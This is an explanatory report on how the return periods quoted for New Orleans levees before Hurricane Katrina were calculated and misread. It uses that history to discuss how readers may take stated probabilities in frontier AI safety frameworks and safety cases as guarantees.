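# Return periods, levees and AI safety cases: how stated probabilities come to be read as guarantees

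## Background: return periods, design storms and safety cases

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005. Its storm surge, the mass of seawater that a hurricane drives ashore, went over and through the levees and floodwalls around New Orleans. The water covered 80 per cent of the city and all of neighbouring St. Bernard Parish, according to *Levee Exhibit with Photos*, by the advocacy group Levees.org. After the flood, the US Army Corps of Engineers commissioned a history of the levees, *Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain & Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (Woolley and Shabman, 2008), which puts the toll at more than 1,600 people dead or missing and presumed dead. Direct flood damage in greater New Orleans was close to $28 billion.

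Three days after landfall the head of the Corps, Lieutenant General Carl Strock, briefed reporters by telephone. His explanation, according to ENR's *Corps officials say New Orleans flood walls were in good condition*, was that the Corps had designed the levees along Lake Pontchartrain for a "200-to-300-year storm" and Katrina was worse. A select committee of the House of Representatives used the same figure in its report on the disaster, *A Failure of Initiative*.

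A 200-year storm has a 1-in-200 chance of occurring in any given year, which adds up to about a 14% chance over 30 years of owning a house. A resident could easily take the name to mean a storm that nobody alive needed to worry about. The figure also covers only the storm, not the chance that a floodwall gives way before the water reaches its top, as happened at four places during Katrina.

Companies that build the most capable AI models now publish policies and arguments about another kind of rare disaster, and researchers have proposed that these companies set numerical limits on the risk. The levee figure helps us ask whether readers will find those statements more reassuring than they should, but we first need to define some terms.

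### Return period and annual exceedance probability

The return period of an event is the average time between events of at least that size. Hydrologists also call it the recurrence interval, as in USGS's *100 year flood*, a primer from the United States Geological Survey, the federal agency that measures the country's rivers. Behind the number of years there is a yearly chance, the annual exceedance probability: the chance that an event larger than a stated size occurs in any one year. If T is the return period in years and p is the annual exceedance probability, then

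p = 1/T

A 200-year storm therefore has an annual exceedance probability of 1/200, or 0.5 per cent. The return period is the reciprocal of the annual probability p because N years should have about N × p events, an average of one every 1/p years. A thousand years, for example, should have about five 200-year storms.

For rivers, hydrologists estimate p from records. They take the highest flow of each year at a measuring station, fit a statistical distribution to those annual peaks, and find the flow that has, say, a 1 per cent chance per year under that distribution. USGS asks for at least ten years of data and has more confidence in estimates based on thirty. The phrase "100-year flood" leaves out the estimate's margin of error. USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* gives a range for the Big Piney River in Missouri, where the agency is 90 per cent sure that the 1 per cent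 flood has a flow between 36,600 and 56,400 cubic feet per second. The difference in river height between those two flows is a little over two feet.

A return period also does not specify how high the water will rise. Woolley and Shabman point out that surges of very different heights can have the same return period in different places, and that the difference between a 100-year and a 200-year surge in one place might be a few inches or several feet. Only a local study can determine the difference for a particular place.

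### The chance over several decades

People live behind a levee for longer than a year, so the useful quantity is the chance of at least one exceedance during some longer span. It is easiest to reach by way of its opposite. A single year passes without an exceedance with probability 1 − p. If what happens in one year has no bearing on the next, the probabilities multiply, and n years in a row pass without an exceedance with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one is whatever remains:

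chance of at least one exceedance in n years = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 200-year storm, p = 0.005, so the chance of at least one in a single year is 0.5 per cent. Over 30 years, the length of a common American mortgage, the chance of having none is 0.995 to the power of 30, or about 0.860. The chance of at least one is therefore 14.0 per cent, or about one in seven. Over 50 years it is 22.2 per cent. The table compares these results with those for 100-year and 300-year events.

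| Return period | Chance in 1 year | Chance in 30 years | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.0% | 26.0% | 39.5% |
| 200 years | 0.5% | 14.0% | 22.2% |
| 300 years | 0.33% | 9.5% | 15.4% |

The 100-year row matters in the United States because the government chose the 1 per cent flood in the 1960s as the basis for its National Flood Insurance Program. USGS gives the 26 per cent figure as the chance that a home in the 100-year floodplain floods at least once during its mortgage. *Frequently Asked Questions on Flood Statistics* (2007), from the county agency VC Public Works, gives the 39.5 per cent figure for a flood-control project with a 50-year life.

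Even at 300 years, the higher end of General Strock's range, there is nearly a one-in-ten chance of a storm larger than the stated one within 30 years. That risk is much lower than under the 100-year standard, and a city might sensibly accept it, but it is far from "not in our lifetime".

### Why 200 years need not pass between 200-year storms

The 200 years are an average over a very long run, and individual gaps between storms vary widely. Under the formula, a given stretch of 200 years has a 63 per cent chance of at least one 200-year storm and a 37 per cent chance of none. Half of all gaps are shorter than about 139 years, but a minority of very long gaps raise the average to 200. A storm last year does not change the chance of one this year, which is still 0.5 per cent, and the chance of another within a decade is close to 5 per cent.

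USGS estimates the 10-year flood on the Embarras River in Illinois at about 31,100 cubic feet per second. Over 98 years, the intervals between floods larger than that ranged from 4 to 28 years and averaged about 10.

USGS acknowledges that terms like "100-year flood" can mislead people who do not know flood science. It and other agencies now encourage the term "1-percent AEP flood", where AEP stands for annual exceedance probability. In its primer, USGS says people find years easier to understand when comparing floods, but the percentage is a useful reminder that one rare flood does not make the next less likely.

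### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula treats the years as independent and p as fixed. Both are simplifications, and the second does more damage.

Big storms may come in clusters, for instance if hurricanes are more common in some decades than in others. If the long-run average stays the same, clustering concentrates the storms in fewer decades. A given 30-year span is then somewhat more likely to have no big storm, but a span that has one is more likely to have another.

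A fixed p requires that the climate, the city and its defences all stay as they were when p was calculated. The climate determines how often storms of a given strength occur. The height of the ground and of the levee determines which storms send water over the top, and New Orleans had the added problem that it was sinking. As the city grows, the same flood does more harm, even if its probability has not changed. For rivers, USGS lists new dams, paved land and long-term climate patterns among the things that can make what was once a 100-year flood more or less frequent.

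When p changes from year to year, the chance of no exceedance over the whole period is the product of each year's chance of no exceedance. Suppose a levee initially has a 0.5 per cent annual chance that a surge exceeds its height, and that after 15 years the ground has sunk enough to double that to 1 per cent. The chance of at least one exceedance over 30 years is then 20.2 per cent instead of 14.0. People told at the start that they had "200-year protection" could not tell from that phrase that the risk had risen.

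### Design storms

An engineer cannot decide how high to build from a probability alone, and also needs a particular storm to plan for, with particular winds and water, called the design storm. The Corps's *Glossary of Coastal Terminology* (2003) defines it as a hypothetical extreme storm that coastal structures are often designed to withstand, with a severity that the designers choose by judging how much risk of damage or failure is acceptable.

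For New Orleans the design storm was the Standard Project Hurricane, which the Corps defined in 1962 as the hurricane to expect from the most severe combination of weather conditions "reasonably characteristic of the region". In the plan that Congress authorised in 1965 this meant a central pressure of 27.6 inches of mercury and winds of 100 miles per hour at 30 nautical miles from the centre, a storm much like one that had struck in September 1915. Woolley and Shabman divide the design work that followed into three steps:

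1. The planners select the storm.
2. They estimate how high its surge would stand at each stretch of the levee, leaving out the waves. Along the south shore of Lake Pontchartrain the answer was 11.2 feet. Because no single storm track produces the worst surge everywhere, they moved the hypothetical storm along a series of paths.
3. They add height for the waves, and the total is the design elevation of the structure.

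"Reasonably characteristic" is a weaker standard than "possible". The Corps used the term Probable Maximum Hurricane for the worst combination of conditions that it considered reasonably possible in a region. Its *Glossary of Coastal Terminology* describes that storm as substantially more severe than the Standard Project Hurricane. In its 1965 manual on the equivalent standard for river floods, which Woolley and Shabman reproduce, the Corps warned that absolute protection is seldom practicable and that as a rule "some risk must be accepted".

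In 1978 Colonel Early Rush, the Corps' district commander for New Orleans, told a congressional hearing that economists had favoured a lower standard, which had a better ratio of benefits to costs, but that the threat to human life required the Standard Project Hurricane. His testimony appears in *A Failure of Initiative*.

The Corps described the same levees in two ways. Its term for the design storm that a project is built to withstand is the "degree of protection", which in New Orleans was the Standard Project Hurricane. The "level of protection" expresses the same thing as a return period, such as 1 in 200 years. The Corps chose the New Orleans storm for its severity and calculated a return period afterwards, for use in economic analysis and public communication. It acknowledged that the calculation was a rough approximation. The public mostly heard the return period, which sounds like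 the more exact description.

### The AI terms

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The rest of this report uses four terms from frontier AI governance.

A **frontier safety framework** is a company-wide, published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from all of the company's most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis by the evaluation group METR, counted twelve published examples, including policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. More recently, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model. If the risk remaining after safeguards is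 higher than OpenAI accepts, the company does not release the model without further measures.

A **capability threshold** is a level of model ability that triggers further safeguards or a decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older policy still in force, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first such case on 1 September 2026. The company had concluded that its model Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A threshold of this sort includes no probability of harm and resembles the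 mark on a river gauge at which a town starts an evacuation.

A **risk threshold** is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm that will be accepted. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a system poses unacceptable risk if its chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is one in ten million per year or higher. Converted by p = 1/T, that limit is a return period of ten million years, and over 30 years it allows a chance of about three in a million. The example only illustrates the form such a limit could take, and no company had adopted it. But it has the same parts as a flood standard, which also sets a size of event, a yearly chance and a line between what is tolerable and what is not.

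A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety had once meant following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a company could follow every rule without asking whether the whole system was safe. Under the safety case approach, a system is instead presumed unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

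Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts and sketch an example for a hypothetical AI model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is the risk threshold just described. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such a disaster even if it tries. The evidence would be test results, reports from outside experts who attacked the model, and the expert advice behind each limit that the model must not exceed. The scope states the conditions under which the safety case holds. It includes a margin for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and software around the model, and once that margin is used up, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

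A safety case in this sense must show that a developer followed its own framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. The framework is closer to the Corps' general policy of using the Standard Project Hurricane wherever lives were at stake, while the safety case is closer to an argument that a particular levee, on its own soil, will work. Full safety cases for frontier AI are still more of an aim than a practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

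### Why compare them with a levee standard

The New Orleans history is a reasonable comparison for these documents. In both fields, specialists decide in advance how severe a case their defences must meet, then build or test against it. Everyone else receives a short statement of the outcome, either a return period for a levee or a finding that a model falls below a threshold or that its remaining risk is acceptable. The people who live with the consequences can seldom check the work behind that statement. A levee's return period also becomes outdated as the ground sinks and new storms enter the record. An assessment of a model becomes outdated as users find better ways to draw out its abilities, which is why the sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes an expiry condition.

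The comparison is inexact in an important way, because the New Orleans figure was the chance of a storm bigger than the design storm, while a risk threshold like the one-in-ten-million example limits the chance of harm from any cause. The chance of harm is more useful to know but much harder to establish.

Well before anyone applied safety cases to AI, critics in safety engineering argued that the method creates a false sense of assurance, because an adequate safety case is very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, report this criticism. They add that practitioners mostly consider the method effective, though there is little empirical evidence either way.

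## How the 1-in-200 and 1-in-300 figures for New Orleans were calculated

Woolley and Shabman show from the Corps' files that its New Orleans District, the local office that planned the levees, had settled on the Standard Project Hurricane by 1956. Nobody had yet specified the storm's winds or pressure, or estimated how often it might strike. Corps policy already called for levees in riverside cities to hold back an equivalent river flood, and the District applied the same rule to flooding from the sea.

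### A storm drawn from 42 hurricanes

Howard Graham of the US Weather Bureau and Dwight Nunn of the Corps quantified the idea in 1959. They plotted the central pressure of severe hurricanes, which is lower in stronger storms, against where each had struck the coast from Texas to Maine. Then they drew a curve around the points, leaving a few extreme storms outside it, and used the curve to find the design storm for each stretch of coast. They treated wind speed the same way.

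This requires a good record of past storms but no probability, and the record was thin. For the 400 miles of Gulf coast that included New Orleans, which the Weather Bureau called Zone B, Graham and Nunn had 42 hurricanes from 57 years. Their curve included the worst of these, so the design storm was about as bad as anything the region had experienced. To estimate how much worse a storm could get, the District had to draw on evidence from the Atlantic coast.

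### From the storm to the height of the wall

The second step was to convert the storm into a water level. The planners added up the tide, the rise caused by low air pressure, the water that wind piles against the shore, and the further rise where a channel narrows or grows shallow. They plotted the storm tracks by hand and used a one-dimensional model, which was normal at the time. They calibrated it with a correction factor that brought the calculated surges into line with those of hurricanes in 1915 and 1947. Where the surge had to cross marsh, they subtracted one foot for every 2.75 miles inland. The calculated water level was 11.9 feet at Chalmette, southeast of the city, and 11.2 feet along the lake.

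In the third step, the planners estimated how far waves would run up the face of each levee. Where they expected little wave action, they added a fixed margin called freeboard, often only one or two feet. They designed for the "significant wave", which the District defined in its *Hurricane Study, Interim Survey Report, Lake Pontchartrain, Louisiana and Vicinity* (1962) as the average height of the highest third of waves. About 14 per cent of waves would be higher than this and might splash over, but the planners expected them to do little harm.

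The planners also ran the Probable Maximum Hurricane through the same calculation, which gave a surge of 12.7 feet on the lakeshore and 13.8 feet at Chalmette, only a foot or two above the design surge. The levees facing southeast at Chalmette were to stand at 16 feet. By these figures, the height added for waves would hold back even the worst surge the planners thought possible. They promised the central part of New Orleans "essentially complete protection from all hurricanes".

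In 1962, the District expected little more than some waves splashing over in a storm worse than the design storm, so it did not think a 201-year storm would overwhelm the project. The return period did not reflect this margin of safety, which depended entirely on the worst possible storm being only slightly worse than the design storm.

### Attaching a return period

The Corps had to show Congress that the project's benefits exceeded its costs, and it measured the benefits as flood damage avoided in an average year. To calculate this, it needed a probability for each height of water. In the Department of the Army's *Lake Pontchartrain and Vicinity, Louisiana* (1965), on which Congress based its authorisation, Louisiana's public works department cited the Corps' estimate that the design storm would cause $475 million in damage. A flood of that size adds about $2.4 million to average annual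 damage if its chance is 1 in 200 a year, and twice as much if its chance is 1 in 100. The full calculation added up floods of every size and put the benefits at 14 times the cost for the main part of the project and 4 times for Chalmette.

The Weather Bureau estimated that each year there was a 1 per cent chance of a Standard Project Hurricane somewhere in Zone B and a 0.5 per cent chance of one striking the New Orleans area, which is the 1-in-200 figure.

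To get from the zone to the city, the District's planners assumed that the critical part of a hurricane was 50 miles wide. Because storms usually cross the coast at an angle, that swath would cover about 80 miles of shoreline on average. This is a fifth of Zone B, so they gave each locality a fifth of the zone's storm frequencies. But a fifth of 1 per cent is 0.2 per cent, or one storm in 500 years rather than 200. Woolley and Shabman quote both the method and the 200-year result without reconciling them. The difference may have arisen when the planners adjusted their curve to match observed floods, but that is a guess.

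The adjustment was necessary because a storm's frequency is not the same thing as the frequency of a water level. The planners wanted a curve that gave the yearly chance of the water reaching each height. Ideally they would have drawn it from a long series of high-water marks, but they had too few, and they had to correct the marks for two hurricanes, in 1893 and 1901, that had stalled over the area. So they built a second, synthetic curve:

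1. They took the estimated frequency of storms at each central pressure.
2. They calculated how high the water would rise if such storms followed certain selected tracks.
3. They paired the heights with the frequencies to make a curve.

The final curve took its shape from the synthetic data and its position from the observed floods. This was a sensible use of scarce evidence, and the District reported checking the procedure in areas with better records. But the observed floods could constrain the curve only at heights they had reached. A 57-year record has only about a one-in-four chance of containing a 200-year storm, so the curve depended on the model at the height that mattered most.

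### 200, 250, 300 or 40 years

Over the next three decades the Corps produced several different return periods for what was supposed to be the same standard.

| Year | Return period | What it described |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | About 200 years | The design storm, across the project area |
| 1978 | About 250 years | The design storm, as then estimated |
| 1978 | 35 to 40 years | The planned levees without barriers at the entrances to the lake |
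| 1984 | About 300 years | The design storm for levees along Lake Pontchartrain |
| 1984 | About 200 years | The design storm for Chalmette and other levees away from the lake |
| 1994 | 250 years | The design storm, in notes for Corps officials testifying to Congress |

The two 1978 figures come from a Corps memo, *Lake Pontchartrain Hurricane Protection Project Level of Protection*. The original plan included barriers, huge gates to stop a surge from entering Lake Pontchartrain, and the planners set the height of the lakefront levees assuming the barriers would be built. In December 1977 a federal court halted work on the barriers because the Corps had not properly studied their environmental effects. Without the barriers, according to the memo, the levees as designed would protect only against a storm with a return period of about 35 to 40 years. The chance of at least one larger storm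 during a 30-year mortgage would then be better than even.

The 200-year figure had always described the protection the project would provide once it was finished, and in 1978 the project was far from finished.

The Corps gave up on the barriers in 1985 and designed higher levees along the lake instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting New Orleans* attributes the change to the lawsuit, the project's economics and local preferences, and says the Corps intended the new design to give the same protection as the old one. The District's 1984 study of the change nevertheless gave the lakefront a return period of 300 years and kept 200 years for the rest.

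Woolley and Shabman found no explanation for the new number, but they infer that it came from the height of the levees. The District had designed much higher levees along the lakefront while leaving the estimated surge almost unchanged, so a levee there should withstand a rarer event. That is plausible, but it means the return period now described the levees' capacity, although the District still presented it as the frequency of the design storm. The 1984 study also acknowledged that "a SPH event does not have a specific frequency", because the Standard Project Hurricane was a family of storms, each on the worst track for a different stretch of levee.

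In his briefing after Katrina, General Strock referred to a "200-to-300-year storm". The two numbers match the 1984 figures, which were for different levees, but his phrasing makes them sound like a margin of error around a single estimate.

### Betsy, Camille and the revised storm

Hurricane Betsy struck in September 1965, weeks before the project became law. Its winds and pressure were close to those of the design storm, but southeast of the city the water rose higher than planners had expected in a design storm. Two days after authorisation, the District Engineer warned the Division, the regional office above the District, in a letter that a storm like Betsy on a worse track would overtop the planned levees. He asked to design for the Probable Maximum Hurricane instead.

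The Division replied within days that the law left room to reconsider the degree of protection. The District then raised the planned levees by one or two feet. Woolley and Shabman conclude that the increase allowed for stronger waves, the third step of the design, and that the storm's central pressure and maximum wind stayed the same. This was the last general increase in the design heights, and later increases applied only to the lakefront levees, to make up for the missing barriers.

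In August 1969, within four years of the project's authorisation, Hurricane Camille came ashore about 100 miles from New Orleans with a surge of 22 to 25 feet. Within weeks the District's head of hydraulics reported that Camille had been stronger than the Probable Maximum Hurricane, which the 1962 analysis had treated as the limit. The planners had set the lowest pressure reasonably possible in the region at 26.9 inches of mercury, and Camille's was about 26.84.

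Camille did not send a record surge into New Orleans, and one storm says little by itself about a 200-year average. Its importance lay in what it did to the margin. The District had expected its levees to contain every possible surge because the worst storm seemed only slightly worse than the design storm. In 1979 the National Weather Service, as the Weather Bureau had become, recalculated both storms with the newer hurricanes included:

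| | 1959 estimate | 1979 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Project Hurricane, central pressure | 27.6 inches | 27.35 inches |
| Probable Maximum Hurricane, central pressure | 26.9 inches | 26.2 inches |
| Probable Maximum Hurricane, wind speed | 115 mph | 133 mph |

The design storm had become a little stronger, and the worst possible storm, called the Probable Maximum Hurricane, had become much stronger. By 1984 its surge was well above the tops of the levees as designed. Woolley and Shabman infer that the true return period had fallen below 200 years, but nobody calculated a new one.

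The District knew about the revision and included the new pressure for the Standard Project Hurricane in its 1984 study. But it did not use that pressure to recalculate the surge, and it left out the new Probable Maximum Hurricane. The study covered only the parts of the project that would change if the barriers were dropped. The District explained in a 1989 design document that it had kept the old storm so that all segments of the project would be compatible. In 1990 it was still using the old pressure of 27.6 inches to design the floodwalls on the 17th Street drainage canal.

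### Sinking ground and old benchmarks

To build a levee to an elevation of 14 feet, contractors measure from benchmarks, which are fixed markers whose official elevations surveyors have measured. In New Orleans the benchmarks were sinking with the ground, so their official elevations gradually became too high. A levee built to 14 feet using an outdated benchmark would stand lower than that.

In the early 1980s the National Geodetic Survey, the federal agency responsible for the markers, corrected the elevations to account for about twenty years of sinking. In August 1985 the District decided not to adopt the corrections for projects already under way, and kept using elevations from around 1964. It argued that new sections built to the correct height would stand above the old ones, which would become "fuseplugs", the places where the water comes through first. It also argued that rebuilding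 the finished sections to match would be impractical.

Making every section equally low does not make the people inside the ring any safer, though there is some logic to it, since a ring of levees is only as good as its lowest stretch. The District also did not reduce the return period to match. When the Division approved the policy, it said the District should consider reanalysing, and if necessary modifying, levees in dense urban areas where the changes would "drastically reduce the level of protection".

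An older mistake also made the walls lower than intended. The engineers had calculated design heights from local sea level, but the builders measured from a national reference surface established in 1929, and everyone assumed that the two were the same. By the early 1990s the reference surface was about a foot below local sea level, so a wall designed to stand 14 feet above the sea stood about 13 feet above it, even with a perfect survey. According to the Corps' engineering investigation after Katrina, this mistake left the walls along the city's drainage canals one to two feet too low, and later settlement lowered them further.

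An error of one foot can matter even on a 14-foot wall. Along the shipping canals on the city's eastern side, the design allowed only one foot of freeboard above the surge, so an error of that size would use up the whole margin.

### What the District knew by the early 1990s

In 1993 the District asked a Corps laboratory whether the levees were still high enough, given the revised storm and the changes in elevation. The Coastal Engineering Research Center's *Lake Pontchartrain Storm Surge Pilot Study* (1993) used an early version of the new ADCIRC computer model. Its results suggested that, even for the original design storm, the old calculations had overestimated the surge along the lake and underestimated it along the shipping canals and the eastern side of Chalmette. The 1979 storm raised the surge by one or two feet on some tracks under one set of assumptions and made little difference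 under another.

The pilot study gave the District reason to investigate further, although it did not prove that the entire system fell short. In September 1994 the District asked the Division for permission to restudy the project. It wrote that protection "appears to be deficient in some reaches" and would get worse, because sinking land, rising seas and benchmark changes had reduced it by about a foot over 30 years. The restudy was also meant to estimate how often the design storm should be expected.

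The District then decided that ADCIRC was not ready, because the model became unstable when engineers tried to reproduce Betsy, the kind of storm it was meant to predict. The District spent between $1 million and $2 million improving it from 1995 to 2004, and outside reviewers approved it in January 2004. The restudy had made little progress when Katrina hit the following year. By then, engineers in the District had known in general terms for about a decade that the stated level of protection was too high, but they had no replacement figure they trusted.

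### Cost, delay and authorisation

Woolley and Shabman attribute the District's choices mainly to the pressures it faced. They were working under contract to a Corps institute, and Claims Journal (2007) pointed out their long ties to it when their draft appeared. The Corps had also asked them to explain the decisions rather than judge them. Some caution is therefore reasonable where their explanation favors the District. But the documents behind their account are public, and several of their findings are plainly damaging to the Corps.

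The project's estimated cost rose from $80 million in 1965 to more than $700 million by 2005 because of inflation and design changes. Local governments had to pay 30 per cent, which in 1965 meant about $24 million in land and cash. The same share of $700 million would be $210 million. The Corps' national construction budget stayed roughly flat after 1980. Some local sponsors doubted that the design surge was realistic, and in the early 1980s they asked the District to analyse a cheaper plan with 100-year protection.

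The delays made people less willing to change the design. In 1971 the Corps expected to finish in 1978, but by 1976 it had pushed the date back to 1991. Strengthening the design after Betsy had been fairly easy because construction had not begun. Once it had, adopting a new design storm would have meant rebuilding finished levees while other neighbourhoods were still waiting for theirs. When the District met local officials in 2002 to discuss a study of stronger protection, the officials told it to finish the existing projects first.

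The third obstacle was legal. The District believed Congress had authorised protection against a storm with the exact pressure and wind speed in the 1962 report. On that reading, protecting against a stronger Standard Project Hurricane would be a different project and need special approval from the Chief of Engineers or a new Act of Congress. This argument is weaker than the other two, because the Division had taken a broader view of the same law in 1965 and the Chief of Engineers used his own discretion to replace the barriers twenty years later. Still, a request for either would have needed solid technical evidence, which the District did not think it had until the surge model worked.

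These pressures explain why the District did not build higher walls, but not why it kept describing the old protection as if nothing had changed. Woolley and Shabman doubt that better reporting would have produced stronger levees by 2005, or that levees at their full design height would have prevented most of the flooding. But they argue that the District should have shared what it knew, however imprecise, because others might have changed their plans for evacuation, drainage pumps or new housing.

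### The annual budget sheet

The Corps had no procedure for checking each year whether a project under construction could still do what Congress had authorised. Inspectors checked completed levees annually for visible problems such as uncut grass, burrowing animals and erosion, so they could pass a levee that was two feet too low.

The only routine report to Congress and the administration was the budget justification sheet, a short document the District prepared each year to support its request for money. District and Division staff did not consider it the place to raise doubts about the design. Every year the District gave the same assurance in it that the completed project would protect against the Standard Project Hurricane, with a level of protection of roughly 200 years. The sheet also listed how much of the work was complete. By 1994 the figure for Chalmette was 98 per cent, but this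 measured progress towards the design heights of the 1960s and did not account for sections that had sunk or been built too low.

Woolley and Shabman found no record from before 2005 that the District or Division had formally told Corps headquarters, Congress or the local sponsors about the shortfall. The closest thing was a three-sentence note that the District added to the budget sheet from 2003. It acknowledged that land loss and settlement "may have impacted the ability of the project to withstand the design storm", and said work on computer models would continue. The main statement on the same sheet still promised protection against the Standard Project Hurricane.

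## The chance of a bigger storm and the chance that the levee fails

Even with an up-to-date return period, people in New Orleans would not have known how often to expect flooding, because that also depends on whether the walls hold in storms that don't send water over the top.

### From water levels to a failure probability

Exceedance probability is about the water, and failure probability is about the area behind the levee, which can flood from any cause. To get from one to the other, engineers take each height the water might reach, estimate how likely the levee is to fail at that height, and add up the results:

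failure probability = sum over all water levels of (chance of that level × chance of failure at that level)

In symbols, with h for the highest water level of the year and F for failure,

P(F) = Σ P(h) × P(F | h)

The term P(F | h) is the chance that the levee fails if the year's highest water level is h. Each year has only one highest level, so it counts only once.

Here is an invented example, in which any water over the top counts as a failure:

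| Highest water of the year | Chance per year | Chance of failure at that level | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the crest | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| High, but below the crest | 4.5% | 20% | 0.9% |
| Lower | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| All levels | 100% | | 1.4% |

An engineer could truthfully call this "200-year protection", because the water tops the levee in only 0.5 per cent of years. But the area behind it has a 1.4 per cent chance of flooding each year, or about 1 in 71. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one flood is 34.5 per cent, compared with the 14.0 per cent someone would calculate from the 200-year figure.

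Nearly two-thirds of the risk in this example comes from water that the levee was tall enough to hold, so extra height is a poor way to reduce it. If the owners raise the crest enough to halve the chance of overtopping, the failure probability falls only to 1.2 per cent, or about 1 in 83, because the surges that no longer go over the top still have a 20 per cent chance of breaking the levee. If the owners instead halve the chance of a breach at high water, the failure probability falls to 0.95 per cent, or about 1 in 105.

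### The walls that broke before the water reached the top

After Katrina the Corps set up the Interagency Performance Evaluation Taskforce (IPET), with about 150 engineers and scientists from government, universities and private firms. Four Corps engineers summarised its findings on the breaches in *Overview of New Orleans Levee Failures* (Sills, Vroman and colleagues, 2008), which counts 50 major breaches and attributes all but four to overtopping and erosion. The other four breaches were all in I-walls, which are thin concrete walls on top of earth levees, held up by rows of steel sheets driven into the ground.

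Three of the four stood on the drainage canals, which carry rainwater from the city to Lake Pontchartrain but also let the surge in from the lake.

| Breach | Estimated time | Water level | Top of wall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th Street Canal | 6:30 am | 7.3 ft | 12.5 ft | 5.2 ft |
| London Avenue Canal, north | 7:30 am | 8.9 ft | 12.9 ft | 4.0 ft |
| London Avenue Canal, south | 8:00 am | 9.5 ft | 12.9 ft | 3.4 ft |

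The fourth was on the east bank of the Industrial Canal, a shipping canal beside the Lower Ninth Ward. About 200 feet of wall failed there between 4:30 and 5:00 am, and the water did not top the rest of the wall until about 7:30.

These levels are estimates. The investigators worked out the time of each breach from eyewitnesses, photographs and stopped clocks, then took the water level at that time from a reconstructed record of the lake's rise. They found no eyewitness to the northern London Avenue breach. But in that record, the lake rose less than two feet an hour, so even an error of an hour would not close any of the gaps in the table.

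The 17th Street levee stood on peat over very soft clay, and it slid sideways on the clay. Engineers guard against this with a factor of safety, which is the strength of the soil divided by the force pushing on it. If the ratio drops below one, the levee slides. At the Corps' request, the American Society of Civil Engineers assembled a panel to review IPET's work. The panel's report, *The New Orleans Hurricane Protection System* (Andersen, Battjes et al., 2007), found that the designers had overestimated the soil's strength. In the layer that gave way, twice as many soil measurements fell below the design value as above it. The designers had also pooled samples from about a mile and a half of levee, although the ground in New Orleans varies from place to place.

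The designers also overlooked the gap that could open between the wall and the earth on the canal side. As the canal rose, the wall leaned away from the water and this gap opened. Water filled it and pushed on the buried steel as well as on the concrete above. The Independent Levee Investigation Team's *Findings and Recommendations* (2006), from a separate, Berkeley-led inquiry, blames the Corps for neglecting this possibility even though the Corps's own full-scale field tests had pointed to it.

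None of these mistakes would have changed the return period, because they concern P(F | h), the chance that the levee fails at a given water level. A hydrologist could have calculated the frequency of every surge correctly without discovering any of them.

The investigators agreed on the main point here, that the three drainage canal walls failed with the water well below their tops, but they disagreed about some of the mechanisms. IPET thought the water-filled gap was a key factor in all four failures. The Berkeley-led team attributed two of the drainage canal breaches to sliding soil and the third to underseepage, which is water forced through the ground beneath the steel sheets. It also blamed underseepage for both large breaches on the east bank of the Industrial Canal, while IPET concluded that overtopping caused the southern one. A National Research Council committee that reviewed IPET's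 work for the Army had called its account of the 17th Street breach plausible but "not fully convincing". In *The IPET Draft Final Report*, the committee expected the argument to continue.

### Breaches that followed overtopping

At the other breaches in IPET's count, the water went over the top first. The size of the storm alone may not explain all of these breaches, because a levee can survive overtopping. If it does, water pours in only while the surge is above the crest. If the levee erodes away, the surge comes through the hole, and the flooding can continue long after the peak has passed.

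The Independent Levee Investigation Team accepted that Katrina's surge would inevitably overtop some levees on the eastern side, given the heights Congress had authorised, but not that the levees had to collapse. Along Lake Borgne, east of the city, the builders had used sand and shell dredged from a nearby shipping channel, which washed away quickly. Large parts of that levee were also several feet below their final height because money for the last stage of construction had not arrived. The team thought that if this outer levee had stayed intact, the swamp between it and a lower second levee should have absorbed most of the water coming over. Instead, the surge crossed the swamp almost undiminished and easily topped the second levee.

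The team recommended compacted clay, with armour on the exposed faces. For floodwalls it suggested a cheaper measure, a concrete splash pad behind the wall to stop falling water from digging out the soil that supports it. It concluded that such protection could have prevented one breach on the southern edge of New Orleans East at little extra cost. According to the team, the Corps had believed that federal rules on authorised levels of protection did not allow it. If so, the Corps passed up a way to make a levee less likely to fail because of a rule about the level of protection.

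Sills and colleagues report that earth levees without concrete walls breached only after water had gone over them, and that the damage depended on the soil type, how well the builders had compacted it, and the severity of the surge and waves. This supports the Berkeley-led team's view that construction mattered even where the surge exceeded what the levees were designed for.

### How much water came through the breaches

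Sills and colleagues give IPET's estimates for two of the flooded basins. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.

| Basin | Total water | Breaches | Rain | Overtopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main part of the city | 105,000 acre-feet | 66% | 21% | 13%, including the effect of idle pumps |
| St. Bernard and the Lower Ninth Ward | 429,000 acre-feet | 63% | 8% | 29% |

Andersen and colleagues likewise attribute about two-thirds of the flooding across the metropolitan area to breaches. These figures include breaches of every kind, so they do not measure how much water entered through walls that failed before the water reached their tops. In the St. Bernard basin, most of the breaches followed overtopping.

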